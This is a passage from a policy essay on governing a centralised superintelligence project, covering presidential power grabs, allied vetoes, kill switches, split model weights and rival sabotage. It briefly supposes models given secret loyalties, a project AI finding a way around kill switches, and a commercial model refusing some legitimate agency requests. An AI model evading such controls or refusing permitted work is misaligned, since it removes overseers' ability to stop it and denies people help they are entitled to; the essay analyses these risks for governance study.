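The project could remain a private partner of the government instead of becoming part of it. Its owners would then have their own interests and could go to court. Congress could end the arrangement by law, and a president might achieve much of the same result without Congress by threatening the company's contracts or invoking the Defense Production Act. Doing so would lead to lawsuits, compensation and frightened investors, and to diplomatic trouble if foreigners owned shares. None of these obstacles would matter if the company's leaders wanted the same thing as the president.

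Several companies could sell the project's models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to safety testing and pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Whoever runs the project could undo this by holding back new models. A company that did so would lose revenue, but a publicly funded project would lose little. If the project stopped sharing models altogether, the companies would probably object in public. Withholding only the capabilities for hacking and weapons design would be much easier. Many of these exceptions would be justified, but they would cover the capabilities a plotter needs most.

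Nobody in the project could abolish congressional oversight, but the executive could withhold information from Congress by classifying the work, as it did with the Manhattan Project. A president would face almost no consequences for this while the work stayed secret. Judicial oversight is harder to remove, but judges can act only if someone brings a case, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that many would defer to the Pentagon on a secret defence programme.

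Developers could also build rules into the AI, as in Cotra's proposal for models that obey the law. Such a model might refuse an illegal order even when no human was left to refuse it. But the people who train the model could remove the rule. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The agency had a good reason, but a developer could loosen a model's limits just as promptly for a bad one. Removing a rule becomes difficult or risky only if retraining needs many people's approval or leaves records that outsiders can read.

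Authority inside the project could be divided so that the officials who control the computers, the training and the audits must all approve a major step. A president who can dismiss all of them can keep replacing them until they agree, though this would bring some resignations and bad publicity. Legal protection against dismissal would make this harder if the courts upheld it. Technical locks could add a further obstacle. Bostrom mentions a mechanism that would disable AI hardware remotely if enough key-holders agreed, and a similar design could require several keys to start a training run.

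### Whether the safeguards would bind a powerful project

Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plans for such safeguards that were nearly robust enough. They ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power. A company with competitors has to keep selling to survive, but a single project would share its models only because a policy required it, and policies are easier to reverse than market incentives.

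Forethought's later report on coups offers one reply, which is that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who might take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years on a plot that could put them in prison. To deter such people, a safeguard only has to make the early steps slow and risky. Reeves, who didn't take his job to seize power, might have given up if his order to make future systems loyal to him had needed a second signature.

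The Anthropic dispute makes this reply less reassuring. The two limits were in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Seven months later, the Pentagon blacklisted the company for refusing to drop the limits. Nobody involved was planning a coup, but officials who would never stage one can still remove safeguards because they find them irritating, and the next person in charge may be less scrupulous.

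Outside evaluators would make it harder to remove a safeguard quietly. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had evaluators working inside the company, where they are better placed to notice this than testers who can only send a model questions. But they need the company's permission to be there. A company that removed them would have to explain this to customers, who could switch to a rival that had kept its evaluators. A national project would have no such rival and could cite secrecy, so its evaluators would need a legal right of access.

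Congress might pass such a law, because neither party can be sure who will be president when superintelligence arrives, and each may prefer a restrained project to the risk of an unrestrained one under its opponents. The sitting president has less reason to agree, since he knows he would run the project until his term ends, and if he vetoed the law, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. He might more readily accept limits that bind only his successors, but those wouldn't apply until the next president takes office in January 2029, and Aschenbrenner expects The Project to be running by 2027 or 2028.

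## Whether an allied coalition could restrain the winner

Allied governments could act as a check on the project that doesn't depend on anyone in Washington. For example, the Dutch government could attach a condition to the export of chip-making machines, which a president couldn't veto as he could a bill limiting the project. Aschenbrenner hopes allies will act as a check, and in *IV. The Project* he suggests one bargain for close allies and another for everyone else.

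In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build superintelligence together with its close allies. He wants to include Britain for DeepMind (Google's London-based AI lab), Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democratic allies for their industry. Besides adding resources, the allies would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the project's power. His model is the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

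The coalition would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a deal modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they use AI. Aschenbrenner expects the US to enforce this nonproliferation regime if necessary.

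The coalition that exists so far is much more modest. In November 2026 the US, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains under Pax Silica, a US-led partnership (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It does not cover joint control of any AI system. The US did not sign that month's Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety by six other countries and ten companies, although its treasury secretary took part in the talks (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

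### What became of Britain's right of consent

The consent clause had legal effect at first. According to US State Department records, the United States needed British agreement before it used the bomb on Japan. Britain agreed in July 1945, about a month before Hiroshima, and never used the clause to refuse anything.

That November, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum, preserved in US State Department files, that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Less than nine months later, Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing most nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted on the act.

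Leading senators found out about the consent clause in 1947. Robert Lovett, then under secretary of state, later recalled that Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were "very disturbed" and pressed hard for its removal, according to a US State Department record. Britain badly needed Marshall Plan aid, which Congress would have to approve. In January 1948, Britain gave up the right of consent and let the Americans have more of the uranium ore that the two countries had secured together, in return for a limited exchange of information. The new arrangement, called the Modus Vivendi, was only a committee minute. According to an American official's notes in the State Department files, such an informal arrangement did not need Senate confirmation.

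Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The US agreed to share weapons information again in 1958, once Britain had shown that it could build these weapons without American help, but did not restore the right of consent.

Aschenbrenner's precedent therefore weakens his argument. In 1943 Britain had scientists and early research that the Americans wanted. By 1946 the Americans had a working bomb and the factories to make more, so Britain's veto depended on their goodwill. Secrecy weakened the veto further, because Congress didn't know about the promise and so had no reason to defend it.

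The senators also had a respectable objection that a foreign prime minister could overrule an elected president. An allied veto over superintelligence would face the same objection. The veto would be more likely to last if the Senate had openly approved it as part of a treaty.

### What an ally would need to hold

Britain did keep a say over the use of American air bases on its own soil. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that using the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. The wording was vague, but Britain had leverage because the Americans needed the bases and Britain controlled the land around them.

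The most detailed plan for giving allies something comparable is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential to chip production, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches to shut the data centres down. Each member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

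Chips are the allies' best bargaining tool before the project wins. They could refuse to supply the US, or threaten to supply China instead. Forethought accepts that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments might make them if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. Once the project had won, chips would give the allies less leverage, because the project would already have a huge stock of them and AI that could design new ways to make more. Similarly, uranium ore was one of Britain's best bargaining tools in 1947, but by the late 1950s the US had plenty of its own.

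Kill switches and split weights would last longer, but the project's AI might find a way around them. American soldiers could also seize a switch located inside the US. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one, because running a model requires usable weights on some machine, and whoever controls that machine might copy them.

The voting rules look weaker on closer inspection. The US would hold 52% of the equity and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Only countries could vote, but companies could buy up to 23% of the equity. If they bought all of it and their shares dropped out of the count, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds vote threshold by itself. Only the founders'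 rule would then restrain it. With nine founders, the US would need five others to agree, so any four allied founders could block a major decision.

An ally with its own frontier AI would be in the strongest position to restrain the project, because it could check the project's claims and the project could not cut it off from the technology. But under the plan, members would ban frontier training outside the project. They could run copies of the project's models in their own countries, but any secret loyalty in the models would also be in the copies.

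Allies would also have to be willing to use their veto. They have more reason to resist an American president who threatens them than one who abolishes elections at home but leaves them alone, so American voters can't count on allied governments to defend the US Constitution. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Greece stayed in the alliance after its army seized power in 1967.

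### The first project as a world government

These arrangements matter much more if the project ends up running the world. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen without anyone planning it.

Whoever builds AGI has to decide what it will obey. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle any question the AI's written rules left unclear and could change those rules. The board would then control the AGI and every system the AGI built. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone reacted. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop everyone else from building superintelligence. The board would decide whether the project gave any power back, for example by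 publishing its models.

How likely this is depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders during it. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim to know, but they think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take it over. Other countries might force a national project to share its models by threatening war or cutting off its chip supply. Bringing in allies would add checks inside the project, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to resist, because a coalition would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

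They draw some tentative conclusions from this scenario. Governments should lead the project, because corporate boards were never designed to hold political power. Several democracies should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. The first arrangement should expire after a set period, since people will be better at designing a world government after more thought and with AI's help.

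They also want each country to have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could take over by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. But one vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. They acknowledge that fixed shares could become badly unfair as populations change.

MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the world government scenario makes these features more desirable. Judging whether the features are desirable all things considered would mean weighing many other factors.

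### Leaving out most of humanity

Their most controversial conclusion is that democracies should govern the project without the rest of the world. One practical reason is that the US would probably refuse to share power so widely and might proceed alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the military. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%.

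The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about who would govern the world well, because people who want a strong leader at home might strongly object to a foreign one. Even 31% is a large share of the public in the countries that would hold all the power, so the coalition would also need protection against its own members' voters.

They also argue that preventing a dictatorship matters far more for moral diversity than extending representation to everyone. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

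The comparison with dictatorship is persuasive, but the scale can't show that leaving people out matters little. Every tenfold increase counts equally on it, so replacing a dictator with a committee of ten counts for as much as going from 800 million represented people to eight billion. Giving women the vote roughly doubled the electorate, which is an increase of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, but few people would call it a minor improvement.

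The idea that including more people brings diminishing returns makes some sense for moral diversity, because 100 million people chosen at random would hold most of the moral views in the world. But the founding members are mostly rich countries, so their people would not be a random sample. People also want a vote so that the government has to take their interests into account, whether or not their views are unusual.

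The same arithmetic gives little reason to include allies. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, a little over twice the US population, which is a gain of about a third of an order of magnitude on this scale. The case for including allies therefore depends on whether they could stop an American leader from becoming a dictator.

### Intelsat as a model

Forethought's preferred model for such a project is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The US could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed ground stations abroad. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries.

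According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members were deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

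The US had promised to renegotiate, and it did. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%, no matter how much it used the system. The American company that had managed the network also lost that role. This is evidence that a dominant country will sometimes honour a promise to give up control.

But the allies gained leverage over time. Europe was too far behind to build a rival system in 1964, but it had one by the 1980s. Allies of an AGI project could instead lose leverage. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner, and by then the allies might have nothing left that the project needs. It would be safer to settle the final voting shares before the project wins and require broad agreement to change them.

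Armed forces also kept their own satellite systems, so the US never had to let allies vote on its military communications. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has more important military uses, but argues that the US depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites. Before the project wins, that dependence could get allies a better deal than Intelsat's members had.

### Countries that never consented

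The nonproliferation offer is different because most of the countries it would bind would have no vote. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets some states keep a weapon that others must give up, but it applies only to countries that joined, and they can leave on three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three now have nuclear weapons. A regime that prevented anyone else from building superintelligence could not allow such exceptions.

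Consent alone would not make the project legitimate either. In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that the agreement of states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states may have no real alternative. Their standard still requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution should also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and follow its own rules and stated goals. Outsiders need enough reliable information to judge whether it does, and a way to challenge its terms.

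The coalition could meet some of these conditions. People in Nigeria or Indonesia would have reason to accept rules that prevented a terrorist group from using superintelligence to design a plague. But India, Brazil and Indonesia are democracies outside the core American allies, and if they refused, a coalition of democracies would impose its will on hundreds of millions of voters. The coalition would fail the information condition if the project was secret. Whether it met the human rights condition would depend on the penalties. Forethought's plan would cut countries off from AI-related trade if they kept training frontier models, and that trade could eventually include most medicines.

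Whether the regime brings enough benefit depends on the alternatives. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the US and China to halt the development of superintelligence while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two sides don't trust each other. The coalition has a better case if such an agreement isn't feasible. If it is, the agreement would be much easier to justify to other countries, because its enforcers would be giving up superintelligence too.

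Countries are already under some pressure to choose sides. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that in August 2026 the US drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. Agreement under that kind of pressure is weak evidence that a country accepts the terms.

### Why rivals might attack first

China might sabotage the project rather than wait to hear the offer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence would give China a reason to disable the project before it finished, because China could be destroyed along with everyone else if the project lost control of its AI, and would be at the project's mercy if it kept control.

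Other countries could begin by spying on the project, then bribe insiders to tamper with the models or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, they could attack the power supply or cooling systems, and eventually fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the project would be very hard to defend. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave them open to spies and hackers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear deterrent, and expect it to discourage any country from attempting an AI monopoly.

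Nuclear history only partly supports the idea that countries would attack a rival to stop it gaining a powerful new weapon. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the US attacked neither country. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by stealing designs and building its own bomb. China might do the same with AI if it expected to catch up. An intelligence explosion could make catching up impossible, which would make sabotage more tempting than it was in the 1940s. Openly bombing American data centres would still risk nuclear war, so secret sabotage seems much more likely.

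The fear of sabotage could also damage the project's legitimacy at home. Project leaders who expect spies and saboteurs will restrict what staff, Congress and allies can see, and will try to finish before anyone can stop them.

### Making a promise of restraint credible

Aschenbrenner's offer is meant to calm this fear, but a promise not to use superintelligence offensively is worth little if nobody can punish the winner for breaking it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the US promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Countries that gave up their own AI projects would be trusting a much stronger power.

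Forethought would offer countries outside the coalition cheap access to restricted models, a promise to respect their sovereignty and a combined 10% of the project's equity. This would give them a reason to cooperate, but the coalition could withdraw any of these benefits. Inspection and joint off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour, would be a stronger safeguard. AI inspectors could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it was building dangerous new models, without revealing any secrets. If China had a working off-switch, it would not have to rely on American goodwill.

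Few American politicians would agree to that, and it would help only while the project remained vulnerable. To make its promise believable, a coalition has to stop short of a decisive strategic advantage, or at least delay it until the others have some protection. Aschenbrenner wants a clear lead so that the US can be careful, but a larger lead would make the promise harder to believe.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would make a different promise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He completely rules out mass surveillance of a democracy's own people and mass propaganda aimed at them. He thinks autonomous weapons have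 legitimate uses but worries that a handful of people could control a drone army.

These limits would help protect the coalition's citizens but would do much less for people outside it, because Amodei regards the same tools as legitimate against autocracies and wants intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read that would have little reason to believe an American promise not to use superintelligence offensively. Amodei could reply that autocracies will use AI this way regardless, and that democracies would be exposed if only they held back. That gives democracies a reason to arm, but it doesn't make the nonproliferation offer easier to accept.

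Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition whose members share chips and deny them to adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. For example, courts might hold an off-switch for autonomous weapons, and members would ban the use of such weapons against their own people. The threat of losing access to chips could make a small country follow these rules, but it would be much less effective against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.
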